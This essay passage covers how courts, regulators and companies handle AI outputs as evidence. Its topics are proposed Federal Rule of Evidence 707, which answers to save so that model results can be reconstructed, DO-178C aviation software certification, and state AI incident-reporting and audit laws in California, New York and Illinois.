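American judges have been considering how federal courts should treat evidence like Copilot's figures. The proposed Rule 707, which Law360 quotes, would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet Rule 702's standards for expert testimony, which are sufficient facts or data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule would exempt the output of "basic scientific instruments".

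The draft's exemption separates familiar devices from newer ones, much as people do when they contrast drills with language models. A court would not need a hearing about an ordinary thermometer, presumably because people already know how it works and how inaccurate it can be. A program that always repeats its output would still have to satisfy Rule 702, because the draft doesn't exempt programs for being deterministic.

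The proposal is not in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that its parent committee sent the rule back for revision and further study in June 2026. The American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, had called the rule too broad. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers it redundant and that the advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for the fall.

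The charge of redundancy has some force, because federal courts already have Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate evidence by describing the process behind it and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, notes that a memo for the committee criticised this rule for confusing authenticity with reliability. It also warned that repealing the rule might affect simple machine evidence. Rule 707 would not have changed the *Weber* case, because Ranson testified as an expert and New York's state courts follow their own rules.

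### What to save when an answer can't be repeated

A casino settles a dispute about a throw by watching the video, because throwing the die again would not show how it landed the first time. Users of a language model can similarly save each answer when the model produces it.

The text of the answer is only the start. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need:

- the complete input, including hidden instructions from the company, earlier messages and any documents or web pages the model had read
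- the complete output, including any commands that other software then carried out
- the exact model version, not just the product's public name
- the temperature, the seed and other settings
- the time, the serving software and, where possible, what came from the cache
- the name of anyone who approved the result, and what that person saw

Ranson had kept too little record of his use of Copilot and couldn't say what he had typed, so nobody could check whether he had asked the right question. The court tested Copilot in general with three queries of its own but could not recreate his.

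Even if nobody can reproduce the original answer exactly, a good record also lets an investigator run the same input through the same model version 1,000 times and count how often the same kind of mistake appears. If the health app recommends the dangerous dose in 300 of those runs, ordinary testing of that question should have found the problem. If the app never recommends it, the rate is probably below 0.3%, and the maker has a better argument that the mistake was hard to discover. Anthropic did something similar when it recreated one of its 2026 security incidents as a simulation.

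Reruns like these are possible only while the model exists. If the provider has retired it, the saved answer shows what the model wrote but not how likely that answer was. A company that expects claims over several years would need to keep a copy of the model or have a contract that obliges the provider to keep it.

The company that keeps the logs may be the defendant in a lawsuit, so other people need a way to tell whether it has changed them. The company can calculate a short digital fingerprint of each day's log and deposit it with an outsider. Changing even one character of the log would change the fingerprint. A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the log was complete to begin with. Detailed logs also contain private conversations, which the company has to protect and eventually delete.

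Storage is rarely the obstacle. If a conversation takes up 10 kilobytes, a million take up 10 gigabytes, which is less than many phones hold.

### What aviation asks of flight software

Aviation regulators ask for strong evidence that flight software is safe before an aircraft carries people. The usual standard is DO-178C (2011), which was published by the American standards organisation RTCA and is accepted by regulators in the United States and Europe. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from no effect on safety to a catastrophe, and requires more evidence when that effect is more serious.

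At the highest level, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and account for any code that no requirement explains. They must also test that each condition in a decision affects the result by itself. Suppose a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft on landing only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. One test makes both conditions true, and two more make each condition false in turn. A decision with ten conditions may need as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

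Certification under DO-178C is based mostly on evidence of careful work, which doesn't guarantee that the software is free of faults. The standard doesn't require engineers to measure the software's failure rate because, as Butler and Finelli calculated, nobody could test a program for long enough to show that it meets the required rate. Engineers must also keep everything needed to rebuild exactly the same program years later.

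A language model would fit these demands poorly. Developers could not trace a requirement about termination fees to particular numbers among its billions of parameters. The program that runs the model is ordinary code, but testing it thoroughly would reveal little, because it performs much the same multiplications for a correct summary as for a wrong one. Developers can meet the demand for record-keeping more easily, by archiving the parameters and software of every version.

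Airliners also carry flight recorders, so investigators can usually work out what happened even when the aircraft can't fly again. Most users of language models need good records more than aviation does, because their checks beforehand are much weaker than aviation's strict ones.

### Reporting and audits in three American states

Three states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers report on themselves. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares them:

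| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

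These laws cover severe dangers, so a false refund rule would not trigger a report. To meet their deadlines, a developer must find out quickly what its model did, which is difficult without good logs. Incident reports alone are not enough to calculate a failure rate.

Audits could fill in some of this if auditors are allowed to see the logs and rerun the model. An audit that mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework will be only as demanding as that framework.
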